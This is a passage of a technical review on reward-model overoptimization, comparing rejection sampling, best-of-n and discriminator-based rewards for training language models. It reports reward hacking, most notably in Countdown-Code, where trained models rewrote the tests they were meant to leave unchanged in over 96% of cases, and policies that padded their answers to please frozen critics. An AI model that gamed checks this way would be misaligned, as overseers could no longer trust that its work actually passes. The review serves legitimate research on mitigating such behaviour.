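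They then retrained the counselling reward model to correct the faults they had found, adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred reply scored highly and had none of the listed faults, while the other reply had at least one. Accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A new policy trained against the corrected model again raised its reward while the benchmark score declined, and most of its exploits were new. Nguyen and colleagues saw much the same result when they retrained their digit classifiers in 2014. But the correction to the counselling model was weaker than a round of iterated RLHF, because no person judged the new pairs. The old reward model also helped choose the preferred replies, so some of its errors probably carried over.

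Their own method keeps the reward model frozen and adds a changing set of penalties to the reward. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and may add one to a list. A smaller model checks every answer against the list, and each fault lowers the reward by half a point. With these penalties, the counselling score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, and the creative writing score ended at 60.5, compared with 54.8 without them. The habit of starting with "Okay" spread just as before until the large model added it to the list, so the method can react to an exploit only after it has appeared. The model that wrote the penalties, GLM 5.2, also graded the main counselling benchmark, so its grades may have favoured policies trained to avoid the faults it notices.

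## Discriminator rejection sampling compared with best-of-n sampling

A program can improve a model's output without further training by drawing several samples and using a frozen critic's scores to choose which to keep. Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model as the critic, and discriminator rejection sampling uses a GAN's discriminator. If the critic is accurate, discriminator rejection sampling stops at matching the distribution of the real data, while best-of-n narrows towards a single output as n grows.

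### Filtering a generator's images

Most GAN projects discard the discriminator after training. In *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) used it to filter the trained generator's images. Their method is based on rejection sampling, a classical statistical technique that turns samples from one distribution into samples from another by throwing some of them away.

The best discriminator's raw score s(x) is the log of the density ratio, so p_data(x)/p_gen(x) = e^(s(x)). Let M be the largest value of this ratio over all images. The program generates an image x and keeps it with probability

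a(x) = p_data(x) / (M · p_gen(x)).

Dividing by M ensures that this probability never exceeds 1. The density of generating x and then keeping it is p_gen(x) · a(x), which equals p_data(x)/M. The generator's density cancels, so the kept images follow the real distribution exactly. The program keeps a fraction 1/M of the images it generates.

A filter can't add images that the generator never makes, and correcting the share of images that it makes too rarely requires generating and discarding many others. If men in hats make up 1% of the real photographs but only one in a million generated ones, M is at least 10,000, and the program has to discard at least 9,999 of every 10,000 images.

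The derivation assumes an optimal discriminator and a known M, so Azadi and colleagues had to approximate both. They first trained the discriminator further against the finished generator. Their ImageNet generator came from SAGAN, a GAN trained with the hinge loss, so its discriminator's scores aren't log density ratios. To get those ratios, they added one layer on top of the discriminator and trained that layer with the ordinary classification loss on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. To estimate M, they took the highest ratio among 10,000 generated images and raised the estimate whenever a later image had a higher one.

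They then found that the exact rule would discard almost everything, since 98.9% of the generated images had less than a one in 10,000 chance of acceptance. So they shifted the log-odds of acceptance by a constant γ:

log-odds of keeping x = log(a(x) / (1 − a(x))) − γ.

With γ = 0 this is the exact rule, and a negative γ keeps more images. On ImageNet, "Discriminator Rejection Sampling" set γ separately for each batch so that an image at the 80th percentile had a 50% chance of acceptance. The shift lets the filter accept enough images to be practical, but it weakens the correction. Suppose the exact rule would accept the image at the 80th percentile with probability 0.0001. After the shift, an image with ten times its density ratio has a 91% chance of acceptance, and one with a tenth of its ratio has a 9% chance. The exact rule would be 100 times as likely to accept the first image as the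 second, but the shifted rule is only 10 times as likely.

The filter still helped. On a grid of 25 small clusters of points, it raised the share of generated points that lay near a cluster from 70% to 90% without losing any clusters. On ImageNet, it raised the Inception Score of Azadi and colleagues' best GAN by 22%, from 62.36 to 76.08, and lowered the FID by 8%, from 14.79 to 13.57. The FID is probably the better guide, because the filter tends to discard images that the Inception network can't classify confidently.

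A simpler filter would keep every image above some score. Azadi and colleagues tried this on the 25 clusters, with the threshold set to keep the same share of points as rejection sampling. With the discriminator as GAN training had left it, the filter kept very clean points but from only 4 clusters. After further training of the discriminator, it still missed 5. Random acceptance avoids this because it reduces how often overproduced images appear without removing them entirely.

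### The same scores used in two ways

Suppose a generator makes only three images, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while their probabilities in the real data are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. All three images are flawless, but the generator makes A too often and B too rarely.

The density ratios are 0.8, 1.33 and 1, so M is 1.33, and rejection sampling keeps 60% of the As, all of the Bs and 75% of the Cs. Out of 100 generated images, it keeps 30 As, 30 Bs and 15 Cs, the same proportions as in the real data.

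Best-of-n with the same discriminator uses only the ranking, which puts B first, then C, then A. With n = 4, it returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. It returns C if the draws include at least one C and no B, which has probability 0.7⁴ − 0.5⁴, or about 0.18. It returns B in the remaining 76% of cases.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
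| Real data | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Even best-of-2 sampling matches the real data less closely than the unfiltered generator does. No value of n gives the right proportions, and as n grows, the share of B approaches 100%.

Gao and colleagues, like many others, took the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the original to be log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. In the example, the bound at n = 4 is 0.64, while the true value is 0.56. As n grows, the bound increases without limit, but the true value never exceeds log(1/0.3), or 1.20, because best-of-n can do no more than always return B.

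The difference hardly matters for long answers. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the difference at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002. The formula is less reliable for prompts with short answers, where many of the n samples may be identical.

With rejection sampling, the correction ends once the distributions match. If we retrained the discriminator on the kept images, it would give every image a density ratio of 1, M would be 1, and a second round would keep everything. The retraining is necessary because the old ratios are right for only one correction. Filtering the kept images with them again would overshoot, giving 30% A, 51% B and 19% C.

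*Metropolis-Hastings GAN* (2019), a successor to discriminator rejection sampling, needs no estimate of M. According to *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Ding, Wang and Welch, 2019), the program keeps one current image and repeatedly generates a candidate to replace it. A candidate with a higher density ratio always replaces the current image. Any other candidate replaces it with a probability equal to the candidate's ratio divided by the current image's ratio. After a fixed number of candidates, the program outputs the current image.

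This method takes about as much computation as best-of-n, since both generate a fixed number of images and return one. If the program starts with an image from the generator and considers three candidates, it uses four images, as best-of-4 does. In the example, it returns A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, which are within 0.2 percentage points of their frequencies in the real data. With more candidates, its probabilities get closer to those frequencies, whereas best-of-n moves further from them as n grows.

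In *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2024) proved that when a filter can discard only a certain share of the images (its budget), the best rule keeps each image with probability min(c · p_data/p_gen, 1), where the budget determines c. The same rule is best for a family of measures of mismatch, including the KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences. With a budget of 10% in the example, c is 1, so the program keeps 80% of the As and everything else. The result is 44% A, 33% B and 22% C, which is partway from the generator to the real data. A limited budget makes the correction incomplete but doesn't cause overshooting.

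### What happens when the critic is wrong

All of this assumes that the discriminator's scores are accurate. Suppose the generator also makes a badly flawed image once in every thousand samples, and the discriminator mistakenly gives it a density ratio of 10 even though it never appears in the real data.

Rejection sampling then sets M to 10 and always keeps the flawed image but only about a tenth of the others, so the flawed image makes up 1% of the output, ten times its share before filtering. Best-of-n returns the flawed image whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens 0.4% of the time with n = 4, 10% with n = 100 and 63% with n = 1,000.

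The size of the discriminator's error affects rejection sampling but not best-of-n. If the discriminator had given the flawed image a ratio of 1.4, just above B's, the image would make up only 0.14% of the output after rejection sampling, while best-of-n would return it as often as before. If the ratio were 1,000, rejection sampling would also fail badly, because half its output would be flawed and it would discard 99.8% of the generator's images.

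Averaging the estimated density ratio over the generator's images can catch the worst of these errors. The true ratio averages exactly 1, because p_gen · p_data/p_gen adds up to 1. In the example, an erroneous ratio of 10 raises the average only to 1.01, but a ratio of 1,000 raises it to 2, which a test on 10,000 generated images would probably reveal. Underestimates on other images could hide the error. Reward models have no comparable check, because their scores have no required average.

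Ding and colleagues warn that both discriminator rejection sampling and Metropolis-Hastings GAN depend on a nearly optimal discriminator, which GAN training seldom guarantees. The discriminator can also distort the density ratios by memorizing training images, so both methods adjust it using real images it did not train on. Ding and colleagues instead trained a separate network to estimate the ratio from an image classifier's features, and reported better results than either method.

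### When more samples make answers worse

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied how the true quality of best-of-n answers changes with n. Their analysis replaces each reward model score with its percentile u among the language model's answers to the same prompt, from 0 to 1. The winner among n samples then has percentile u with density n · u^(n−1), whatever the reward model. If q(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u, the average true quality of best-of-n is

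f(n) = ∫ q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du.

They concluded that f changes direction at most once as n grows, so more samples may always help, always hurt, help and then hurt, or hurt and then help. Gao and colleagues measured the "help and then hurt" pattern, which happens when true quality rises with the score among the lowest-scoring answers but falls with it among the highest-scoring ones.

For instance, let q(u) = u − 0.5 · u^10. True quality rises to 0.75 at about the 84th percentile, then falls to 0.5 at the top. The formula then gives f(n) = n/(n + 1) − 0.5 · n/(n + 10). A single sample has an average quality of 0.45, and the best of six averages 0.67. The average then slowly declines towards 0.5 as n grows, so a developer who drew hundreds of samples would lose much of the benefit.

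The published theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose answers below the 50th percentile are bad, those from the 50th to the 99th are good, those from the 99th to the 99.99th are bad, and the top 0.01% are good. Then the best of 7 is good 92% of the time, the best of 1,000 only 10% of the time, and the best of 100,000 almost always, so quality changes direction twice as n grows. The conclusion holds if q(u) changes direction at most once, which is plausible when a single bias, such as a preference for length, causes most of the errors. But in general, one can't assume that a decline or improvement in quality will continue as n grows.

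Best-of-n sampling can start to get worse at small values of n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which performance fell once n passed 16. A quarter of the preference labels in that experiment were wrong, which is roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the n at which f peaks, which gives best-of-n a stopping point. To do this, it needs information from outside the reward model: the true quality of a sample of answers. Their experiments used a second reward model's scores as the true quality and covered 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, about ten million answers in all. Human judges could rate only a tiny fraction of that number, and few of the answers they rated would come from the extreme top of the reward model's ranking,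 where its errors do the most harm.

### Choosing more softly

Soft best-of-n also draws n answers but picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is an answer's reward. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and when λ = 0 the choice doesn't depend on reward.

This change gives the method a target distribution. In the example with three images, let the reward be the log density ratio and λ = 1. The program picks among its samples in proportion to their density ratios. With n = 4, it returns A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.43, 0.37 and 0.20, which approach the probabilities in the real data as n grows. Statisticians call this technique sampling-importance resampling, and Ding and colleagues used it to filter GAN images. Best-of-n lacks such a target, even with a perfect discriminator, because it always takes the sample with the highest score.

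With an ordinary reward model, soft best-of-n approaches the same distribution as ideal RLHF with a KL penalty of strength 1/λ. Khalaf and colleagues also proposed Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many answers, and returns the highest-scoring one. They showed that for the same average reward, its KL divergence exceeds the lowest possible by at most 0.007. A developer can therefore try different penalty strengths without training a new policy for each.

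A discriminator's target is the distribution of the real data, whereas the target for soft best-of-n depends on the developer's choice of λ. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in theory and experiments that softer selection reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor. So choosing λ well requires some idea of how good the reward model is.

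Both methods can still fail badly if n or β is poorly chosen. Suppose about half of a model's answers are useless and get a reward of 0, while the other half are good and get 0.5. One answer in 10,000 is useless but gets a reward of 1 by mistake. Best-of-n sampling with n = 10,000 returns such an answer 63% of the time. The optimal RLHF policy with a KL penalty of strength β = 0.05 returns one 82% of the time.

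Ichihara and colleagues explain that maximizing reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case reward when an adversary may lower the scores within certain limits. The adversary can lower the score of an answer that the original model gives with probability p by at most β · log(1/p). For the flawed answer at β = 0.05, this limit is 0.46, so the penalty can offset less than half of the reward model's actual error.

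### Rejection sampling for reward models

The most direct counterpart of discriminator rejection sampling comes from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), a different group from the R3GAN researchers. They measure a reward model's error by ε², its mean squared error on the original model's own answers, and prove that in bad cases the loss from best-of-n grows like √(n · ε²). If the flawed answer has an error of 1 and appears once in 10,000 answers, ε is only 0.01, so the reward model looks excellent on average. But 10,000 samples will probably include that answer, and the loss is then the full size of the error.

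Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the distribution

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − τ)/β),

where the value of τ makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's weight therefore grows in proportion to its reward above a cutoff, not exponentially. The algorithm draws n answers and sets τ so that their weights average 1, just as true density ratios do. It then goes through answers one by one, accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and returns the first one it accepts. This is the rule that Azadi and colleagues started from, with a weight based on reward in place of the discriminator's density ratio.

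In the example, τ is about 0.4 when β = 0.05. The useless answers get a weight of 0, the good ones a weight of 2 and the flawed one a weight of 12. The algorithm accepts one in six of the good answers and every flawed one, and needs about 12 draws for each answer it returns. The flawed answer makes up 0.12% of the output, and drawing more samples doesn't increase this share. Sampling from the ideal RLHF policy in the same way would take about 8,000 draws per answer, because its largest weight is much higher.

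For a fixed β, the guarantee on quality holds for every large enough n. Quality may still fall as n grows, because it may start above the guaranteed level and drop towards it. The best β depends on the reward model's error and on how much probability the original model gives to good answers, and the developer usually knows neither.

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the benefit of their method over best-of-n depended on the reward model. They used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, to answer school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test, with 8,192 samples per problem. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%, and best-of-n did very slightly better. Many differences on other tests were not statistically significant,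 even though they reported their method's results at the best β. They suggest that tasks with right or wrong answers favour best-of-n because, under their theory, it should be nearly optimal for such tasks.

A weight that grows slowly with reward also limits how often the algorithm returns rare answers that deserve their high scores. If the one answer in 10,000 had been excellent, the algorithm would still have returned it only 0.12% of the time. Block, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the method, is also a co-author of *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), which calls the method too conservative for this reason.

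### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues tried to distinguish the answers on which a reward model is likely to be wrong. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the language model. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those in its training data, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. Their version of best-of-n picks the answer with the highest value of

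r(y) − λ · (prediction error on y).

They used the same weak reward model as in Huang and colleagues' least successful case, and trained the prediction network only on GSM8K. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | Selection by | Best at any n | At n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
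| BigBench-Hard | Reward | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward minus penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| BigBench-Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, and MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, selection worked best when it ignored the reward model and took the most familiar-looking answer. Much of the improvement therefore came from avoiding strange answers rather than from using the reward model better, and the penalty might help a better reward model less. The method still takes a maximum, so it has no target distribution. With enough samples, it will favour answers whose errors neither the reward model nor the prediction network detects.

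In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) vary the degree of caution from prompt to prompt. Their program estimates how the rewards of the sampled answers are distributed near the top. It selects more like best-of-n if very high rewards are rare, and more like Huang and colleagues' method if many answers score near the maximum. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences across a range of models. But the program sets the degree of caution from the reward model's own scores, so it would treat two reward models with the same spread of scores alike, even if one of them ranked the top answers in the wrong order.

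Each of these remedies needs an outside judgement of how far to trust the reward model, in the form of λ, β or a set of true ratings. Discriminator rejection sampling gets its target from examples of real data. Text could have such a target too if a discriminator learned to tell human demonstrations from a model's answers. Researchers have tested such discriminators for reranking answers and for training.

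## Language models trained against frozen and refitted discriminators

A text discriminator is trained to distinguish a language model's answers from demonstrations, which are answers that people or a stronger model wrote. Like an image discriminator, it can be trained without human judgements, so it is practical to refit it at almost every step. Researchers can therefore run the same experiment with a frozen discriminator and with a refitted one. Wiliński and colleagues made this comparison using a discriminator simple enough that they could see what the policy was exploiting.

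### A discriminator with eight features

PARED reduces each answer to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from Gemma 3 27B, a language model that stays fixed. Five measure how much of the answer belongs to each of five topics that a statistical program found in the text beforehand. The last is length, in tokens divided by 2,048. PARED also includes the squares of these 8 numbers and their 28 pairwise products, for a total of 44 quantities. The discriminator, a logistic regression, multiplies each quantity by a learned weight, adds the results to a constant, and passes the sum through the logistic function to get D, its estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. The policy's reward is log D.

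A discriminator this small can detect few differences between the demonstrations and the policy's answers. Wiliński and colleagues show that when the 44 averages are the same for both, it can do no better than give every answer a D of 1/2. The two sets of answers may still differ in anything the eight features leave out.

The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator.

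The group first used the discriminators for best-of-16 sampling, with answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model. They used the AUC to measure how well a discriminator separates demonstrations from the policy's answers. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen policy answer (0.5 is chance). It was 0.875 on held-out answers, but picking the highest-scoring answer of the 16 helped only modestly. An AI judge preferred that answer to another one picked at random in 58.2% of cases, excluding ties.

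Telling two models apart is a different task from ranking one model's answers. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers and only its instructions differed, the AUC fell from 0.875 to 0.676, so much of the original score probably came from recognizing which model wrote the answer. The 16 candidates were also very similar, which left few differences to rank them by.

### The matched runs

The policy in the training experiment was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, after supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations. Both runs first fitted the discriminators to the demonstrations and the starting policy's answers. One run then froze them. After a five-step warm-up, the other refitted them before scoring each new batch. Each refit gave half the weight to the original data and half to the policy's answers from the last 30 steps, paired with the demonstrations for the same prompts.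 Both runs used a KL penalty of β = 0.01.

With frozen discriminators, the policy's average answer grew from 574 tokens in the first 50 steps to 1,480 in the last 50. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. The AUC fell to 0.076, so the discriminators rated a demonstration as more expert-like than one of the policy's answers less than 8% of the time.

The weights show how this happened. In the adult discriminator, length had a weight of 2.57 and its square a weight of 2.75. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens therefore adds about 2.4 to the raw score, which multiplies the odds that the answer is a demonstration by more than ten. (This leaves out the products of length with other features, some of which had negative weights.)

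Length had a positive weight even though the demonstrations were no longer than the policy's answers. Fine-tuning had already made the two sets so similar (the AUC started at about 0.52) that the weights may have picked up faint or accidental patterns, which the policy then followed far outside the range of the data. The runs that started from the original Qwen model, without fine-tuning, fit this explanation. Their AUC started at 0.83, and their answers didn't grow out of control even with frozen discriminators.

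With a refitted discriminator, answer length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens and the AUC ended near 0.54. As longer answers entered the recent data labelled as the policy's, the discriminator stopped scoring extra length as evidence of the expert. Length remained one of the eight features throughout.

The same AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained policy with the original Qwen model. These are the percentages of comparisons the trained policy won, leaving out ties:

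| Features | Starting model | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Fine-tuned | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| All eight | Original | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| Without length | Fine-tuned | 83.7 | 84.6 |
| Without length | Original | 83.2 | 84.6 |

Fine-tuning alone won 79.0%, so training against the frozen discriminators undid most of its benefit. When length was not among the features, freezing did almost no harm. Refitting was valuable here because it corrected that one bad feature. A developer who had known about the problem could have removed the feature, but refitting doesn't require knowing about it in advance.

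But refitting did not bring the fine-tuned policy closer to the demonstrations. A statistical measure of the distance between the two sets of feature values rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the AUC stayed near chance. The discriminator tests only averages, squares and products, so it can miss such a change. The rise from 79.0% to 85.8% therefore needs an explanation other than closer imitation. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that part of it may reflect the judge's preferences about style or length.

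This evidence on freezing comes from one small model with demonstrations written by another AI system, and the confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs. The difference between 58.1% and 85.8% is too large to dismiss on those grounds, and in a direct comparison the policy trained against the refitted discriminator beat the one trained against the frozen discriminator 84.2% of the time. But it is uncertain how often a frozen discriminator would fail this badly with other features or larger models.

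### Distilling a teacher model

A much larger discriminator failed in the same way when Chi and colleagues froze it. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains a student model to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its written answers. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs a score, and it takes the whole answer as input instead of eight numbers.

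For the frozen version, Chi and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data, then trained the discriminator for two passes while the student stayed fixed. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. Within about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536, while the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, the researchers saw no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps.

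Chi and colleagues' refitted discriminator clearly kept answer length from running away, but it may have left a milder form of the same exploit. On the main test set, all five GAD students wrote longer answers than the teacher. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 439 tokens, a third more than the teacher and up from 322 before distillation. A discriminator that had learned the teacher's habits should have penalized the extra length. Chi and colleagues also chose which checkpoint of each student to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length. Human raters still preferred the GAD students to ones that had only copied the teacher's text, so the extra length did not spoil the answers.

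GAD needed several measures to keep the two models in balance, and Chi and colleagues tested them by removing them one at a time. GPT-4o graded the results, and the teacher scored 51.7 on the same scale.

| Student | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | Supervised copying only | 49.2 |
| 7B | Full GAD | 50.8 |
| 7B | Student not warmed up | 49.7 |
| 7B | Discriminator not warmed up | 49.0 |
| 3B | Supervised copying only | 47.5 |
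| 3B | Full GAD | 48.9 |
| 3B | Ordinary GAN classification loss | 47.9 |
| 3B | Discriminator of 7B instead of 3B | 47.8 |

If the student isn't first warmed up on the teacher's answers, the discriminator recognizes its answers too easily at first, which is the perfect-discriminator problem from image GANs. The discriminator needs a warm-up too, because otherwise it gives too little useful feedback, and the student gained nothing over supervised copying. The Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of teacher and student answers, in effect the relativistic loss of R3GAN, worked better than the ordinary loss. A larger discriminator made the 3B student worse, but the 7B student lost only 0.3 points with a discriminator twice its own size.

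GAD may also make the student's output less varied. In a toy test with ten possible values, the teacher's output had several peaks, and the student could produce only a single bell-shaped distribution. Supervised copying spread the student's output across all the values, while GAD concentrated it on the peaks the student could reach. Chi and colleagues consider this an advantage because a small student does better to imitate part of the teacher's behaviour well, but it is a disadvantage for users who want varied answers.

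### Combining a discriminator with a test of correctness

Imitation alone doesn't make a policy solve problems that it couldn't solve before. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, therefore combined a discriminator with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Their method, VARL, multiplies the two:

reward = pass · D,

where pass is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 otherwise. An answer that fails gets nothing, however natural it looks. Using D itself, and not its logarithm or log-odds, keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Log-odds could be negative, and then a correct but unnatural answer would earn less than a wrong one.

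In one test, Damani and colleagues used Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles. The model submits a file with its solution and a file of tests that it is supposed to leave unchanged. The training reward runs the submitted solution against the submitted tests, so the model can earn the reward by rewriting the tests. When a fine-tuned model was trained on this reward alone, it cheated more than 96% of the time at each of three KL penalties (the strongest was β = 0.01). With VARL, it cheated about 1% of the time, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

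The KL penalty was unlikely to prevent this. The cheat appeared in 10% of the demonstrations used for fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model also cheated 10% of the time, a policy that always cheated in the same way would have a KL divergence from that model of log 10, or about 2.3. At β = 0.01, the penalty would be 0.023, compared with a reward of 1 for passing.

A refitted discriminator gives a cheat a lower score as the cheat becomes more common among the policy's answers. Suppose 80% of the policy's passing answers cheat, compared with 10% of the demonstrations. The optimal discriminator then gives a cheat 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 0.11, and an honest answer 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 0.82. VARL multiplies this score by 1 if the answer passes and by 0 if it fails. If honest attempts pass 20% of the time, their average reward is 0.16, which is higher than the 0.11 for a cheat. If the two terms were added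 instead, an honest attempt would average 1.02 and a cheat would get 1.11. Damani and colleagues found that adding them worked much worse on this task, though it made little difference when they trained a model to fix bugs.

Cheating rose briefly around step 30 of the VARL run, then dropped to almost nothing, as expected if the discriminator can penalize a cheat only after it has become common. By the same reasoning, an ideal discriminator would stop penalizing cheating once it fell to 10%, the rate in the demonstrations. The measured rate was well below that, so this reasoning is incomplete.

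In the bug-fixing experiment, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. A model trained on the tests alone did about as well but rewrote whole programs, while VARL's changes were about as small as those of human programmers. A third experiment used short stories, with an AI judge in place of the verifier. More than half the stories from a model trained on the judge's verdict alone had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. VARL kept the mix of tones and styles much closer to the human one, and its win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%.

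Training was also most clearly unstable on the stories. When the discriminator was given the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. This resembles the Dirac-GAN, in which the generator overshoots the data before the discriminator's slope reverses. Damani and colleagues solved the problem by having another language model summarize each story's plot, style and tone, and giving the discriminator only the summary.

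They used several other stabilizers in all three tests:

- The discriminator trained alone for the first 20 steps.
- It then learned only from answers that passed the check, since its score had no effect on the others.
- Half of its training answers from the policy were recent, and half came from a random sample of everything since the start. This guards against the forgetting and cycling that GAN researchers had found.
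- It trained only when its accuracy on the latest answers was below 80%, so that it could not get too far ahead of the policy.

Damani and colleagues also needed a KL penalty for the story-writing policy, because their Llama models didn't train stably without one. They write that these measures reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

### Restoring variety in musical accompaniment

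A discriminator can also counteract the loss of variety that other rewards cause. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to accompany a musician's melody live, choosing each chord before it receives the next note. Its main reward came from frozen models that score how well the chords and melody fit together, and the policy learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything. The group added a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with those in real songs.

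They measured variety with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of sequences contains, and measured harmony by how often the melody note belongs to the chord.

| Training | Variety | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 29.5 | 0.368 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 20.8 | 0.476 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 26.6 | 0.497 |
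| Real songs | 27.9 | 0.727 |

The discriminator restored most of the variety without any loss of harmony. The gain held across three training runs with each method and with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. However, the variety score relies on the internal features of one of the reward models, which weakens this evidence. In live sessions, 12 experienced musicians rated the new system significantly higher than an earlier one for speed of adaptation and for their sense of control. The earlier system had no discriminator, but it was also trained on different songs, so those ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

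Wu and colleagues worried mainly that the discriminator would learn too fast. For the first 200 steps, they updated it once for every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the average reward for the policy's recent answers, −log(1 − D), was above 1.0, which was their definition of fooling the discriminator. A single sequence reaches that level when D is about 0.63. In the run they describe, the discriminator got only 67 rounds of updates while the policy got 1,000. They also trained the discriminator on softened labels instead of 0 and 1, to limit overfitting, and gave the policy a bonus for randomness and a small KL penalty.

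The discriminator did not prevent every exploit. The full reward also penalized violations of simple rules, such as long silences and malformed chords. When Wu and colleagues removed these penalties, the policy learned to write invalid sequences even though the discriminator was still training. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456. Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords lowered variety to 23.5, perhaps because it could then memorize particular songs, as StyleGAN2's discriminator memorized photographs.

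### Keeping the two models in balance

These projects differ in how fast the discriminator learns. Wu and colleagues slowed its learning, whereas Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, updated theirs three times for every policy update because they worried that an undertrained discriminator would give noisy rewards for the policy to exploit. PARED did not have this problem, and Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability. The discriminator there was a logistic regression with 44 weights, which takes almost no time to refit and has no bad local optima, and half of its data never changed.

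Most of these stabilizers control when the discriminator is updated or what data it trains on. Image GANs relied much more on limiting the discriminator's slope. The difference makes sense because a language model receives only the discriminator's scores, not its gradient. Fanconi and colleagues tried limiting the size of the scores, but it hardly mattered. In six versions of the same run, with limits ranging from tight to none, accuracy on school mathematics problems varied only between 52% and 58%, and the version without a limit was one of the two best.

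How often the discriminator gave a score mattered far more. Fanconi and colleagues trained some discriminators to score a whole chain of reasoning at its end and others to score every token. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same kind of problems, scoring at the end gave 85.8% accuracy and scoring every token gave 38.4%, well below the 70.1% from supervised fine-tuning. They think the discriminator's many small mistakes add up to a noisy reward when it scores every token. In some runs the learned reward rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, without any lasting improvement in the answers. In an image GAN, 50% accuracy could mean either that the generator has matched the data or that the discriminator has stopped learning anything useful.

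Warm-up is the stabilizer with the best evidence, since Chi and colleagues showed what happens without it. The other groups mostly used several stabilizers together, so it isn't clear how many were necessary.

### Imitation instead of preference

Refitting keeps the reward accurate for the policy's current answers. A discriminator needs almost no new human labels for this, unlike the reward model in iterated RLHF, but only because it is trained for the easier task of detecting whether an answer looks like a demonstration.

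Suppose the rare 10% of demonstrations in the Countdown example are excellent answers instead of cheats, and the policy has learned to give excellent answers 80% of the time. The discriminator again gives the rare kind 0.11 and the ordinary kind 0.82, which pushes the policy back towards ordinary answers. It penalizes whatever the policy does more often than the expert, whether that is an exploit or an improvement. A reward model trained on preferences is at least meant to distinguish the two.

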